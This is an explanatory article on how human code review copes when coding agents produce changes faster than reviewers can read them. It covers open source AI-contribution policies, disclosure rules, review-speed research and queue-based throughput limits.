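# Human review of AI-generated code when changes arrive faster than reviewers can understand them

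## Code review and the arrival of coding agents

In code review, someone other than the author examines a change to software, usually before it enters the team's shared code. Many companies and open source projects practise some form of it. The practice developed when people wrote code by hand, at a pace their colleagues could follow. AI systems called coding agents now write a large part of the code at some companies, faster than anyone can read it. Teams therefore have to decide what a person must still understand, approve and take responsibility for before a change goes in.

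### One change, from edit to merge

Suppose an online shop promises free shipping on orders of 50 euros or more, and a customer complains that she paid for shipping on an order of exactly 50. A developer traces the problem to a single line of code, which grants free shipping only when the total is greater than 50. He corrects the line in his own copy of the code and adds an automated test, a short program that places an order of exactly 50 euros and checks that shipping is free.

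He then opens a pull request, which is a proposed set of changes to the shared codebase that colleagues can inspect and comment on before anyone accepts it. It includes a description of what he changed and why, and shows the lines he added and removed. (According to *Do Small Code Changes Merge Faster?* (2022), Facebook calls this a "diff", Google a "changelist" and most open source projects a "patch".) A server runs all the project's tests on the proposed code to check whether the correction has broken something elsewhere.

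A colleague reads the change and asks in a comment whether shipping is still free if a customer buys goods for 55 euros and redeems a 10-euro voucher. The developer asks the person who sets the shop's prices and learns that it is not. He adjusts the code, adds a second test and uploads the new version. His colleague approves it, and he merges it into the shared codebase.

The change's review latency is the time it spent waiting for review and under review. The colleague's review was a substantive review because she wrote at least one comment. If she had approved the change without commenting, it would have been a silent approval, and the record wouldn't show whether she had read the change carefully or not at all.

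Teams enforce these steps with merge gates, which are conditions a change must meet before anyone can merge it. Google describes three kinds of approval in a book chapter on its own practice. Another engineer confirms that the code is correct and understandable, an owner of that part of the codebase agrees to accept it, and someone recognised as proficient in the programming language checks its style. One person often gives all three. Gates are looser elsewhere. According to *Modern Code Review* (Sadowski, Söderberg and colleagues, 2018), Microsoft's review tool CodeFlow recorded approvals but let authors proceed without one, whereas Chromium, Google's open source browser project, requires both an explicit approval and an automated check.

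### What review is for

The oldest purpose of code review is finding defects. In 1976 Michael Fagan formalised the code inspection, a meeting in which a group went through a program line by line to find errors. Inspections were slow and hard to schedule, and most organisations have since moved to the lighter form in the shipping example, where colleagues comment through a tool when they have time.

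Bacchelli and Bird (2013), in *Expectations, outcomes, and challenges of modern code review*, examined what this lighter form achieves. They observed and interviewed 17 developers at Microsoft, surveyed 165 managers and 873 programmers, and classified 570 review comments. Finding defects was the top motive for 44% of programmers and 44% of managers. Yet only 14% of the comments concerned defects, and most of those pointed out small logic errors, such as an overlooked edge case. Another 29% concerned improvements to working code, such as making it more readable or removing unused parts.

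Those percentages come from one company and only from discussions with at least two comments. They also don't measure importance, and a single remark about a security hole can matter more than fifty about layout. But they are consistent with complaints from some developers in interviews that reviewers look only for easy errors. Bacchelli and Bird attribute the shortfall to reviewers' difficulty understanding the code. Reviewers had the most trouble understanding the reason for a change, and programmers said finding defects requires more understanding than any other purpose of review. Among the programmers, 91% said unfamiliar files take longer to review, and 82% said reviewers who know the files give different feedback, which they mostly described as deeper.

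People also learn the files by reviewing changes to them. All but one of the interviewed developers named learning as a reason for reviewing code. At Google this was the original purpose. The employee who introduced review there told Sadowski and colleagues that the main aim was to make developers write code that others could understand. Learning and finding mistakes support each other, since a colleague who has read earlier changes to the shipping rules is better able to find a mistake in the next one.

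Review is also meant to make someone answerable for each change. Managers at Microsoft valued it partly because it kept people from making changes in secret. At Google, an engineer who approves a change vouches that the code does what its author claims and that others can understand it, and the review stays on record for anyone who later wants to know where the code came from. Each change that ships has two names on it, the author's and the approver's, so the team knows whom to ask. The record alone does not settle whether either person should bear the blame if the change loses money.

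### From completing lines to proposing whole changes

The first AI coding tools changed this arrangement very little. A completion tool suggests the rest of a line or a short block while a person types, and the person accepts or rejects each suggestion. An author who knows the code's purpose has therefore read it, at least briefly, before it reaches the pull request.

A coding agent works from an instruction, such as that customers with orders of exactly 50 euros should not pay for shipping. It searches the codebase, edits the files, runs the tests, corrects its own errors and opens a pull request with a finished description. The person who gave the instruction may have read every line of the result or none of it. The pull request looks much like any other to the colleague who reviews it, but there may be nobody who can explain a particular choice in the code, such as how it treats vouchers.

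The software engineer Addy Osmani argues in *Agentic Code Review* (2026) that review used to keep pace with authors because a senior engineer could read code faster than a junior could write it. Nobody had planned this difference in speed, and as a side effect of review, the team learned how its system fitted together. Osmani gives no measurements for that period, but Google's figures are consistent with his account. Sadowski and colleagues report that more than 25,000 developers made about 20,000 changes each workday, or less than one change per developer, and that a change typically had a single reviewer. Every author was also a potential reviewer, so hiring more developers also increased the number of people who could review code.

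Coding agents break the link between how much code a company can write and how much it can review, because a company can add agents without adding reviewers. Thoughtworks, a software consultancy, gives the example of an agent that generates 500 lines of code in five seconds, which an engineer then needs thirty minutes to review. These numbers are illustrative rather than measured, and the gap will be smaller for a team that asks for small changes.

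### How much code AI writes

Two companies that build coding agents have published figures for their own code. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) reports that the company's Claude models wrote more than 80% of its merged code as of May 2026, up from the low single digits before it first released its agent Claude Code in February 2025. Google's chief executive, Pichai (2026), reported in *Cloud Next ‘26* that AI generated 75% of the company's new code in April 2026, up from 50% the previous autumn, and that engineers approve this code. The share had been 25% in October 2024, according to The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code is now written by AI*.

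Both figures are self-reported by companies that sell the tools, and outsiders cannot recompute them from what the companies published. They are also not strictly comparable. Anthropic counts lines merged to production that it attributes to Claude in its records. It considers this count more conservative than its leaders' public estimates of 90% or more, which include scripts and experimental code. Pichai does not explain how Google counts, so his 75% may include lines that a person accepted one at a time from a completion tool.

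Redwood Research doubted an earlier claim that AI wrote 90% of the code at Anthropic in *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?*. The share has been lower outside the AI companies. A January 2026 study in *Science*, cited by Fortune (2026), found that AI wrote about 29% of the Python functions from the United States on GitHub. The two companies are therefore probably well ahead of the average software team.

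For reviewers, the amount of code matters more than the share that AI wrote. The number of lines of code that an Anthropic engineer merged per day stayed level from 2021 to 2024. It rose in 2025, when Claude began to run code instead of only suggesting it, and rose more steeply in 2026, when the models began to work alone for longer. By the second quarter of 2026, the typical engineer merged eight times as many lines per day as in 2024. Anthropic warns that this figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because it measures only the quantity of code. But reviewers still have to get through all that code, and the company reports that human review has become a bottleneck. It now also uses automated review, in which Claude reads every proposed change before it is merged.

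### What practitioners say is happening

The effect of the extra code on review itself is harder to establish. Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026), in *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*, started from public records of GitHub pull requests and found that choosing between defensible methods could reverse a result. Agents' pull requests receive more independent review than people's if the developer who instructed the agent counts as an independent reviewer, but less if that developer counts as the author.

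The researchers therefore turned to what software developers write in public about the causes. They gathered 31,079 Reddit threads and 7,630 web articles, or 38,709 documents in all, and used a language model to filter out those that were not really about code review. They then kept only documents from 2025 and 2026, about 9,100 in all, and drew a random sample of 3,100. Three AI coders labelled passages in the sample. One had neutral instructions, one was told to look for ways AI may weaken review, and one was told to look for ways it may strengthen it. Each label came with a verbatim quotation that a person could check. The researchers used these labels to build a causal theory, largely by hand, with 26 factors and 67 links between them.

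Most of the links run through two factors, the reviewer's skill and what Agarwal and colleagues call review depth, the attention a reviewer actually gives to a change. Agents increase the volume of code, which adds to reviewers' load and leads them to skim. Load also reduces their motivation, which makes their reading shallower still. AI-written code tends to look clean and conventional, which makes reviewers less careful, although a reviewer who distrusts AI output can compensate by reading harder and more slowly. Another link is the loss of intent. When no person worked out the reasons for the code, the reviewer has to reconstruct them and has no sure standard for judging whether the code is correct.

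Reviewers who skim do not build a mental model of the system, and the team accumulates cognitive debt, a loss of shared understanding of its own software (Agarwal and colleagues call it "comprehension debt"). This loss in turn makes the next review harder to do well. According to the theory, it can grow even when reviewers are attentive, if they examine only the overall design and leave the individual lines of code to an automated reviewer.

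The practitioners contradict one another on three links, which the theory leaves open. Two are the effects of automated review on code quality and on security, where some report that it catches real defects and others that it misses the serious ones and raises false alarms. The third is the effect of review rules on latency. The researchers expect this to depend on the rules, because requiring human review of every change adds delay, while requiring it only for important changes can shorten the wait. They conclude that, in general, the team rather than AI determines whether software gets better or worse, through the skill of its reviewers and the way it organises review.

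These claims are all hypotheses. Agarwal and colleagues describe their theory as proposed, not validated, and they studied what people write about review without checking what those people do. Enthusiastic early adopters and vendors write a disproportionate share of such material, and language models may have written some of it. The number of times a claim appears in the 3,100 documents therefore doesn't show how widely it is held or whether it is true. The theory is most useful for deciding what to measure, and it explains how two teams can report opposite experiences with the same tools and both be right.

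### Five views and four questions

People agree less about the remedy. Some hold that a person must understand every change before it is merged, whether a person or an agent wrote it. Others would set a throughput limit, a cap on the number or size of changes that can be open or submitted at once, so that reviewers can read them all. Another proposal is to require a decision record before any merge, a short document that states what the team decided and why, which alternatives it rejected, and who made the decision. Others would reserve human review for the changes that could do the most harm and leave the rest to tests and automated review. The most radical proposal is to stop relying on reading code and judge software by how it behaves.

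Much of the disagreement is about four questions. Does human review still work when the number of changes grows faster than the number of reviewers? Can a team maintain agent-written code that none of its members has worked through? Does agent-written documentation help newcomers and maintainers? And who is accountable when someone approves a change that nobody fully understands and it fails?

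## The view that a person must understand every change

The strictest of the five views is that whoever submits a change must have read it and be able to explain and defend it without the agent's help. Open source projects have done the most to turn this view into written rules. Anyone can send them a change, but only a few maintainers, who look after the code and decide what enters it, can review the submissions.

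The rule allows coding agents. Linus Torvalds, who created the Linux operating system and leads work on its core, the kernel, uses one himself. In October 2026 he ridiculed the idea of banning tools and said, "I expect people to understand what they are doing." His reply appears in LinuxStans' *Linux Kernel Quits Making Devs Admit AI Use. Linus Explains* (2026).

### The case for the rule

The person who submits a change can usually check it with less effort than a stranger can. In the shipping example, the developer has read the customer's complaint, knows which line caused it and can ask the person who sets the prices about vouchers. A reviewer who starts from the finished code has to work out the reason for the change, which the reviewers Bacchelli and Bird studied found hardest. If submitters check their own changes, checking also keeps pace with the number of changes, because every change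 has a submitter.

Coding agents weaken this argument somewhat. People who write code by hand know its whole context, while people who use an agent have to rebuild that context, according to a post on the programming blog threedots.tech, *The bottleneck isn't writing code anymore. It's understanding it* (August 2026). Agent users still know what they wanted, but they may know the code no better than the reviewer. A newcomer who asks an agent to repair a compiler, a program that translates source code into machine instructions, probably knows the compiler's code much less well than the reviewer. LLVM, a large open source compiler project, therefore advises newcomers to start with small contributions they can fully understand.

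If the submitter skips the check, the reviewer has to do it. The LLVM project calls unread agent output an "extractive contribution", a term from Nadia Eghbal's book *Working in Public* for a contribution that takes more work to review and merge than it is worth to the project. Maintainers used to review almost anything people sent, because someone who sent a patch was showing interest and might stay. Patches also took effort to write, which kept the number down. Mitchell Hashimoto wrote in *Updated AI usage policy for contributions* (2026), the rules for his terminal program Ghostty, that agents have removed this "natural effort-based backpressure". He estimated that bad contributions had increased at least tenfold, but he gave no count.

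Even a sound change can take too much work to review. The maintainers of the programming language OCaml rejected an AI-generated pull request of 13,000 lines, which Osmani (2026) uses as a warning in *AI writes code faster. Your job is still to prove it works*. The code wasn't necessarily bad, but nobody had time to review so much of it, and the maintainers found AI-written code more taxing to read than human-written code.

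The last argument for this view is that code nobody understands is hard to repair. Osmani asks how an engineer on call can debug code at 2 a.m. if its author can't explain why it works. Suppose the agent in the shipping example had compared the total with 50 euros before subtracting the voucher, and nobody had noticed. A developer who found that line a year later could not tell whether the shop had intended it, and might break something by trying to fix it.

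This argument depends on people being unable to recover lost understanding when they need it. Torvalds supplied a counterexample in October 2026, when someone reported a bug in kernel code too obscure for him to follow and he used AI tools to make sense of it. His tests confirmed the bug and found three more, all dating from 2013. People evidently let code become obscure long before agents existed, and an agent can help an expert understand it again. But Torvalds knows the kernel better than almost anyone, and he wasn't repairing a live service in the middle of the night. Experiments on understanding are a better guide to what ordinary teams can do.

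### What four projects require

Ghostty began requiring contributors to disclose AI use in August 2025. Fedora, a version of Linux maintained by volunteers and the company Red Hat, added its own disclosure requirement during several weeks of public discussion, according to LWN's *Fedora Council approves AI-assisted contributions policy* (2025). Fedora's policy, which Brooks (2025) published in *AI-Assisted Contributions Policy*, is dated 24 October 2025.

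LLVM followed on 16 January 2026, when Kleckner (2026) closed the pull request containing its policy, *Add human-in-the-loop policy for tool-assisted contributions*. According to LLVM's note on the change, the project had managed without a formal ban on nuisance contributions until AI-assisted ones increased during 2025. Hashimoto tightened Ghostty's rules on 22 January. Torvalds accepted the kernel's rules on 10 February 2026, according to the *History log of /linux/Documentation/process/coding-assistants.rst* (2026). The kernel developers have since removed the disclosure tag from them.

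| Project | Disclosure | Human sign-off | Answering reviewers | Penalties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fedora, October 2025 | Required when a "significant part" comes from a tool "without changes"; otherwise advised where useful | Contributor takes responsibility for quality, licensing and usefulness | No explicit duty | No fixed penalty; people report suspected violations to the Fedora Council |
| LLVM, January 2026 | Contributors label "substantial amounts of tool-generated content" | Contributor must "read and review" everything first and is "fully accountable" | Contributors "should be able to answer questions about their work" | Maintainer asks for justification; moderators can lock the discussion |
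| Ghostty, January 2026, wording as of March | All AI use, with the tool and the extent | Contributor "must fully understand all code" | Contributor must be able to explain the change "without the aid of AI tools" | Immediate ban for bad AI-generated content, as announced in January |
| Linux kernel, February 2026, wording as of November | An "Assisted-by" tag at first; no longer required | Contributor reviews all AI-generated code and takes "full responsibility" | No separate duty for AI-assisted changes | None specific to AI |

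Only Ghostty states the whole rule. It lets contributors question an agent until they understand the effects of a change, but they must then be able to explain the change unaided. LLVM comes close, and it "strongly" recommends that people write pull request descriptions themselves. Fedora holds contributors responsible for their work but doesn't say that they must have read it.

A contributor to the Linux kernel adds a line beginning "Signed-off-by" to certify the Developer Certificate of Origin, a statement that he or she has the right to submit the code under the project's licence. Agents "MUST NOT" add this line, because only a person can give such a legal assurance. The line doesn't show whether the person can explain the code, so the kernel's *AI Coding Assistants* lists reviewing the code as a separate duty.

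LLVM also applies its rule to reviewers. It forbids automated review tools from posting comments that no person has checked, and it forbids agents from acting in its online spaces without a person's approval, except for one bot that maintains some build files. It also forbids using AI to fix problems it reserves for newcomers to practice on. Hackaday's *Linux Kernel Drops AI Tag Requirement, Uses Meta AI For Code Reviews* (2026) reports that kernel developers, by contrast, now use an automated review bot called Sashiko and run several AI models on each patch to filter out invented findings.

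Smaller projects have borrowed these texts. webpack, a tool for building websites, repeats LLVM's passage on extractive contributions, and the *AI Usage Policy* of Delve, a Go debugger, adapts Ghostty's. Hackaday's *New Linux Kernel Rules Put The Onus On Humans* (2026) reported that the graphics project Mesa also requires people to understand the generated code they submit, while the operating system NetBSD bans such code.

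### The author's burden of proof

Osmani's version, from January 2026, is meant for teams and requires a developer who opens a pull request to give reviewers evidence that the change works. He proposes a "PR Contract" with four parts. The developer states the purpose in one or two sentences, shows proof such as test results or screenshots, gives the level of risk and the parts AI wrote, and names one or two points on which a colleague's judgement would help. For the shipping correction, the proof could be a passing test and a screenshot of a 50-euro order with free shipping, and the developer could ask for a colleague's judgement on vouchers.

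Osmani argues that an author who can't fill in the form doesn't understand the change well enough to ask for approval. But a completed form doesn't prove that the author understands the change, because an agent can fill in all four parts, and Osmani recommends having agents write and run tests. He therefore adds that people should see for themselves that the code does the right thing and should never commit code they can't explain. Evidence also covers only the cases someone thought to try. The test for an order of exactly 50 euros passed before the colleague asked about vouchers, and it would have kept passing if she hadn't asked.

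Still, a reviewer can check a test result in minutes, and other projects also ask for evidence. LLVM's examples of good practice include a pull request with a proof from Alive2, a tool that checks mathematically whether a compiler preserves a program's meaning when rewriting it. The kernel project instructs AI assistants to attempt a reproducer, a small program that triggers the suspected bug, and to test any fix. According to its instructions, maintainers currently waste too much time on unverified reports and untested fixes.

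Osmani relaxes this requirement for developers who work alone. He quotes the developer Peter Steinberger, who admits that he doesn't read most of his code. Osmani accepts this if the developer has strong tests, tries out the product by hand and reads more of the code when the stakes are higher. In Osmani's account, then, much of the need for understanding comes from having colleagues who must maintain the code. He presents the contract as the practice of "the most successful teams" but doesn't name them or compare them with others.

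### Nobody can observe understanding

A contributor can paste a reviewer's question into an agent and send back the answer. LLVM discourages this because it helps nobody learn, and Ghostty's wording rules out relying on it. Neither project can watch contributors work, so a fluent answer is weaker evidence of understanding than it was when only a person could have written it.

LLVM's procedure avoids part of the problem because maintainers don't have to prove a contributor's state of mind. A maintainer who judges that a contribution breaks the policy posts a standard reply, and the contributor must then justify why it deserves a review. If the contributor doesn't make the change smaller or more useful, moderators can close the discussion. LLVM concedes that nobody can weigh these factors objectively and leaves the decision to maintainers. This saves maintainers time, but a careful newcomer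 whose writing resembles an AI agent's may have to justify work that a known contributor would not.

Others reply that a rule can be worth having even if some people break it. Torvalds, quoted in Root.cz's Czech report *Linus se vyjádřil k AI v jádře*, argued in January 2026 that documentation is for people who act in good faith and will never stop those who send junk. Laurent Pinchart, another kernel developer, has made a similar argument for disclosure, saying that a policy sets out what the project expects and that the kernel's maintainers have always had to deal with cheats and have always rejected their work.

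These replies are reasonable, but they mean the rule depends on honest contributors and on maintainers with time to catch dishonest ones. Kernel maintainers are running short of that time. Lorenzo Stoakes, a developer at the chip designer Arm, has stopped reviewing memory management, core and Rust code outside the areas he maintains, because AI-assisted patches left him too little capacity for proper reviews. CNews' *Загадили все ядро. Суперкрутой разработчик Linux прекратил работу из-за обилия ИИ-кода* (2026) reported this in November, about nine months after the kernel began requiring submitters to review all AI-generated code.

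Hashimoto wants firmer evidence, so he plans to require full transcripts of any AI assistance, matched to the lines that changed, once more tools support it. The transcripts would show whether a contributor had questioned the agent or merely accepted its output, but reviewers would have to read them as well as the code.

### Contributors can leave out disclosure

The Linux kernel is a large-scale test of this objection. The project's original rule was that AI-assisted changes should carry an "Assisted-by" line naming the AI tool and the model. LinuxStans reports a count by the news site LWN, which found the line on only 1,884 of the 18,533 changes in the Linux 7.3 development cycle, or about 10%. At the Maintainers Summit in Prague on 8 October 2026, the graphics maintainer Dave Airlie guessed that roughly 90% of contributors use large language models. Those contributors may not use AI for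 every patch, but LWN also considers the true share of AI-assisted changes to be much higher than 10%.

Some contributors had never read the rule. Others feared a backlash, and few maintainers asked. One developer argued in a July discussion that the rule punished those who obeyed it, because disclosure brought closer scrutiny and nobody could prove that a contributor who stayed silent had used AI. Corbet (2026), in *[PATCH] coding-assistants*, reported that at least one maintainer deleted the tags before applying patches. The summit agreed to drop the requirement, and by early November it was gone from the kernel's document.

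Defenders of disclosure replied in July. Greg Kroah-Hartman (2026), in *Documentation: remove the requirement for LLM attribution*, said that he wanted LLM use to be disclosed so that he could review patches accordingly, and that disclosure was already useful for many patches in his areas. Pinchart (2026), in *coding-assistants: simplify attribution*, answered that concealment carries a penalty too, because kernel development depends on trust and maintainers will demand more of someone who has deceived them. He added that people who claim large gains from AI should be able to accept a slightly stricter review. Stoakes expected instead that newcomers would have to start with no trust and build it up.

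An earlier incident supports Kroah-Hartman. Sasha Levin, a kernel developer at Nvidia, submitted a patch for Linux 6.15 without disclosing that an AI model had written all of it. The patch worked but slowed part of the system, which reviewers and testers missed. Torvalds admitted that the patch had not received a proper review, partly because of the missing label, according to an April 2026 Tom's Hardware article that SoylentNews reposted. Levin later wrote the patch that removed the tag requirement.

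The missing tags are strong evidence against using disclosure to track AI code, but weaker evidence against requiring a person to understand every change, which the kernel still does. Disclosure also doesn't have to fail everywhere. SpecStory's *Mitchell Hashimoto on the AI-Assisted Future of Open Source* reported that about half of Ghostty's pull requests carried an AI disclosure within weeks of its rule taking effect. Nobody knows how many should have carried one, so the figure doesn't measure compliance, but it shows that many contributors will disclose AI use when a small project insists on it.

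### Reading takes back some of the speed

In Thoughtworks' illustration, the rule would add half an hour of reading for the author before the reviewer starts. A team that adopts the rule cannot produce code faster than its members can read it, however many agents the team runs.

Osmani replies that skipping the check only defers the work, and that a pull request without evidence moves it "downstream" to someone else. This argument is persuasive when the code will need review or repair anyway, but weaker for a prototype that the team throws away after a week.

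The threedots.tech post gives a more detailed answer. Its author had just generated a 50,000-line feature that seemed to work, but he considered it too risky to ship unread in a product with real users. He maintains that writing code by hand would not be faster, even though reading and correcting agents' code can take so many hours that it starts to look that way. His remedy is to make agents write more readable code. Torvalds no longer wants to work without his AI tool, though he needed about six months to set it up so that it stopped giving bad answers, and he still ends each session with a long clean-up. Both are experienced programmers describing their own work, and neither timed it against doing the same job by hand.

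The threedots.tech author also makes an exception for user interface code. He often doesn't review it if the interface looks right and works, because he keeps that code separate from the critical parts of the system. This recovers some of the lost speed but drops the requirement that a person understand every change. The team must then decide which code is safe to leave unread, and a wrong decision can let a critical change through unreviewed.

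## The view that changes should be limited to what reviewers can read

Supporters of throughput limits estimate how much code a team can read properly in a day and keep submissions below that amount, even if the team's agents could write more. The limit determines how many changes the team can take on, which a requirement that people understand every change does not specify.

### Why review sets the pace

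The argument comes from manufacturing. In *The Goal*, Eliyahu Goldratt argued that the slowest step of a production line determines its output, so speeding up any other step only piles up half-finished goods. *King Kong vs. Godzilla*, an essay from the software consultancy DataChef, compares unreviewed code to that pile. If every change needs a review and the reviewers have no time to spare, a team that writes twice as much code ships no more than before. *The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* (2026) applies the same theory and proposes giving agents tighter specifications so that they write less code, with fewer defects.

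Goldratt recommended taking other steps before buying more capacity. In DataChef's version, a team first gives tools the work they can do for reviewers, such as checking code layout. It then matches code generation to the reviewers' pace, for example with smaller pull requests, and only then adds capacity. A throughput limit is a strict form of the second step.

Without a size limit, a change can grow too large to review properly. Thoughtworks gives the example of a pull request that alters 3,140 lines in 47 files and rewrites the login, billing and sign-up services. At 200 lines an hour, a rate that research on human-written code supports, one person would need almost 16 hours to read it. Reviewers comment too late to steer the work, and their approval becomes a formality. If the billing part fails, the team has to undo the login and sign-up changes too.

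### How fast people can read code

The best-known figures come from a study at Cisco that ended in May 2006. Over ten months, SmartBear, which sells review software, collected data on 2,500 reviews by 50 developers, who reviewed every change to a conferencing product, 3.2 million lines in all. According to the summary in AgileConnection's *The Largest Case Study of Code Reviews—Ever*, reviewers found far fewer defects per thousand lines once a review exceeded 200 lines. SmartBear recommends reading at most 200 to 400 lines at a time, at less than 300 to 500 lines an hour, for no more than 60 to 90 minutes. It concludes that someone who gets through more than 1,000 lines an hour probably isn't looking at the code at all.

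These limits are less exact than they look. SmartBear measured how well people read by the defects they found per line, but a large change may contain fewer defects per line, perhaps because much of it is repetitive. The summary refers readers to SmartBear's own book for the statistics, and Cisco used SmartBear's product for the reviews. The totals work out at an average of 1,280 lines per review, far above the recommended limit, although a few very large reviews could account for much of that. Conley's blog also quotes the study's finding that when reviewers read faster than 450 lines an hour, they found fewer defects per line than average in 87% of cases. Haste probably explains part of this, but people also read easy code faster, and it may contain fewer defects.

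Kemerer and Paulk (2009) addressed some of these doubts in *The Impact of Design and Code Reviews on Software Quality*. They analysed two sets of programs, one of 371 and one of 246, from the Personal Software Process, a training method in which developers record their own work and review their own programs. After they accounted for developers' ability and other factors, reading speed still significantly affected the share of defects found. At the recommended rate of 200 lines an hour or less, developers found more than half of the defects. Even at that speed they therefore missed many, although they had written the code themselves.

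Formal inspections in Fagan's time were even slower. *Inspection rate*, a University of Washington lecture slide, lists 90 to 125 statements an hour for the inspection meeting and up to 40 person-hours to inspect 500 statements.

All these figures describe code that people wrote. Agent-written code might be quicker to read because it is tidy, or slower because nobody can explain why it was written that way. *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (2026) found that human reviewers exchange 11.8% more rounds of comments on AI-generated code than on human-written code, which suggests more work per change but doesn't measure reading speed. A team that uses agents can therefore start by assuming 200 lines an hour, then replace that figure with its own measurements.

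### A daily limit for a team of six

Suppose six engineers run the online shop, and each uses agents to submit five 150-line changes a day. That makes 30 changes and 4,500 lines a day. At 200 lines an hour, reading them all carefully once takes 22.5 hours, or 3.75 hours for each engineer. Under SmartBear's session limit, each engineer would need at least three sittings. At 400 lines an hour, each would still read for almost two hours a day.

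The six engineers would need almost 19 hours a week for review, and few developers spend that long. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (Newman, Bird and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 2,590 developers at a large software company in July and August 2026, in which the median respondent reported 6 to 10 hours of review a week.

The team can also set its limit by the time it has for review. If each of the six engineers sets aside 75 minutes a day, the team has 7.5 hours, enough to read 1,500 lines. That is 10 changes of 150 lines, a third of what the team now submits each day. Each engineer could then submit at most five changes every three days.

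### Why the limit has to stay below capacity

A team that can review 10 changes a day can still fall behind if it admits 10 a day, because changes don't arrive evenly and some take much longer to review than others. Reviewers with nothing to read on a quiet morning can't save that time for a busy afternoon.

In the simplest queue model, changes arrive at random, review times vary at random, and the team reviews one change at a time. Let λ (lambda) be the average number of changes that arrive in a day, μ (mu) the average number the team can review in a day, and ρ (rho) the ratio λ/μ. Let pₙ be the share of time that exactly n changes are waiting or under review.

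Over a long period, the number of changes in the system must rise from n to n + 1 as often as it falls back from n + 1 to n. Rises happen at the rate λpₙ and falls at the rate μpₙ₊₁, so pₙ₊₁ = ρpₙ. The shares add up to 1, which gives pₙ = (1 − ρ)ρⁿ as long as ρ is less than 1. The average number of changes in the system is then

L = ρ/(1 − ρ) = λ/(μ − λ).

Little's law turns this number into a waiting time. It states that L = λW, where W is the average review latency. If eight changes arrive each day and each stays for half a day, four are present on average. The law holds for any stable queue, however irregular the arrivals. For a team that can review 10 changes a day, the model gives these results:

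| Changes submitted a day | Average number in the system | Average review latency |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 | 0.2 days |
| 8 | 4 | 0.5 days |
| 9 | 9 | 1 day |
| 9.5 | 19 | 2 days |
| 12 | Backlog grows by 2 a day | Keeps rising |

At eight changes a day, the reviewers' queue is empty 20% of the time, which lets them catch up after busy days. At 9.5 a day, it is empty only 5% of the time, and the team waits four times as long for each change while submitting only 19% more. At 12 a day, the queue keeps growing and reaches about 40 changes after four working weeks.

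Unlike the model, a real team has several reviewers, each of whom may know only part of the code, and changes come back for another review after the author revises them. People also respond to a long queue by skimming or skipping reviews, so a short queue doesn't prove that anyone is reading the code. The company in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026), for example, kept pace by routing work around human review rather than by reviewing faster.

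### Caps on open changes

A cap on open changes per author limits how many changes can wait at once. If the six engineers may each have two open, reviewers never face more than 12. By Little's law, if reviewers complete 10 a day, the average latency cannot exceed 1.2 days. But authors can still generate more changes and keep them on their own computers until they are allowed to open another. Those changes are also waiting, but they aren't counted in the queue. The team gains most if authors review a colleague's change instead of generating more of their own.

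GitHub, which hosts much of the world's open source code, introduced such a cap in June 2026. According to GitHub's *How pull request limits are cutting down the noise*, maintainers can limit how many pull requests a user may have open at once if that user lacks write access, which is permission to change the project's code directly. At the limit, the user must close a pull request or get one merged before opening another. Pull requests that an AI agent opens count towards the user's limit, but drafts do not. Maintainers can exempt people they trust. The cap doesn't apply to anyone with write access, so it limits outside contributions but wouldn't restrain a company's own engineers.

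Maintainers who have tried the cap are pleased. Nicholas Tindle of the AutoGPT project is more willing to review a change when he knows its author hasn't just opened five or ten poor ones. Mike McQuaid of Homebrew, which distributes software for Apple computers, hopes to accept outside work at a level his project can handle. GitHub selected these comments to promote its own feature, and its post includes no figures for the queue or the quality of merged changes before and after the cap.

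*Pomona* (Williams, Evripiotis and colleagues, 2026) describes how an engineering team at Bloomberg, the financial data company, limited the number of changes an agent proposed. The agent looks for small improvements to existing code, such as dead code to remove or missing tests to add, and proposes them one at a time. To control the volume, one team member started the agent by hand for each pull request, with a goal of one a day. Between mid-March and mid-June 2026, the agent produced 39 pull requests in 55 working days. The team merged 32 of them (82.1%), and half of the 39 were closed within 2 hours and 14 minutes.

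The low volume may have helped, but so may the choice of work. The agent took only tasks it had rated easy to review, and 26 of the 39 changes fixed violations of an automated style checker's rules. The team kept to roughly the same limit throughout, so its results can't show what would have happened at ten changes a day. Of the 32 merged changes, 25 received only silent approvals, so the high merge rate is weak evidence of careful reading.

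Four of the seven rejected changes were duplicates, created because someone ran the agent again before its previous change was reviewed. The agent now skips any task that an open pull request already covers.

### Caps on size

A size cap limits how much a reviewer has to take in at one sitting, which addresses a common complaint. In the survey by Newman and colleagues, 60% of developers who could compare said they encounter oversized changes more often than before AI-assisted coding, and 13% said less often. Only 18% of respondents had used, or seen others use, a block on changes above a certain size or complexity. About 11% placed it among the two most helpful measures. Respondents chose only among measures they knew, so roughly three in five of those familiar with size blocks put them in their top two.

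Bloomberg's developers told their agent to aim for about 10 changed lines, but the median change had 37 and the largest had 168. The team has since raised the limit to 100 lines and added an automatic check that rejects anything longer. It had merged more than half of the nine changes above 100 lines within one business day, mostly because changes of that size repeated a single simple correction. Williams and colleagues therefore call for better measures of the effort a review takes. Ten lines that decide how the shop subtracts vouchers, for example, could take longer to review than 150 lines of renaming.

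A size cap doesn't reduce the total amount of reading. Thoughtworks' 3,140-line change becomes 21 changes of up to 150 lines, and reviewers still need almost 16 hours to read them. The team has to limit both the number of open changes and their size to control the reviewers' workload. With two open changes each and 150 lines per change, the six engineers can never have more than 1,800 lines waiting, which is nine hours of reading.

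### Reviewing before starting new work

A team can also require engineers to review their colleagues' waiting changes before they start an agent on a new task. This raises review capacity and reduces inflow. Suppose the team receives 12 changes a day and can review 10. If each engineer reads for 90 minutes instead of 75, capacity rises to 12, which only matches the inflow. If the extra reviewing also cuts submissions to 10 a day, the model gives five changes in the system and a latency of half a day.

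The rule conflicts with how some companies judge their staff. One developer told Newman and colleagues about the need "to merge 3 PRs a week", and others felt that such counts matter more than reviewing in performance evaluations. An engineer who puts reviews first then helps colleagues merge more PRs but merges fewer himself. Newman and colleagues recommend that companies include review work in evaluations as well. In their study, 27% of respondents had seen some form of management incentive or encouragement for review.

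### Deciding who may submit

Open source projects can limit the number of people who submit changes instead of the number of changes. GitHub's *New repository settings for configuring pull request access* (2026) describes settings, available since February, that let maintainers turn off pull requests entirely or accept them only from collaborators (users with write access). Visual Studio Magazine's *GitHub extends contribution controls from PRs to issues* (2026) reports that by the end of June, maintainers could also stop outsiders from opening issues, the bug reports and requests that often lead to changes.

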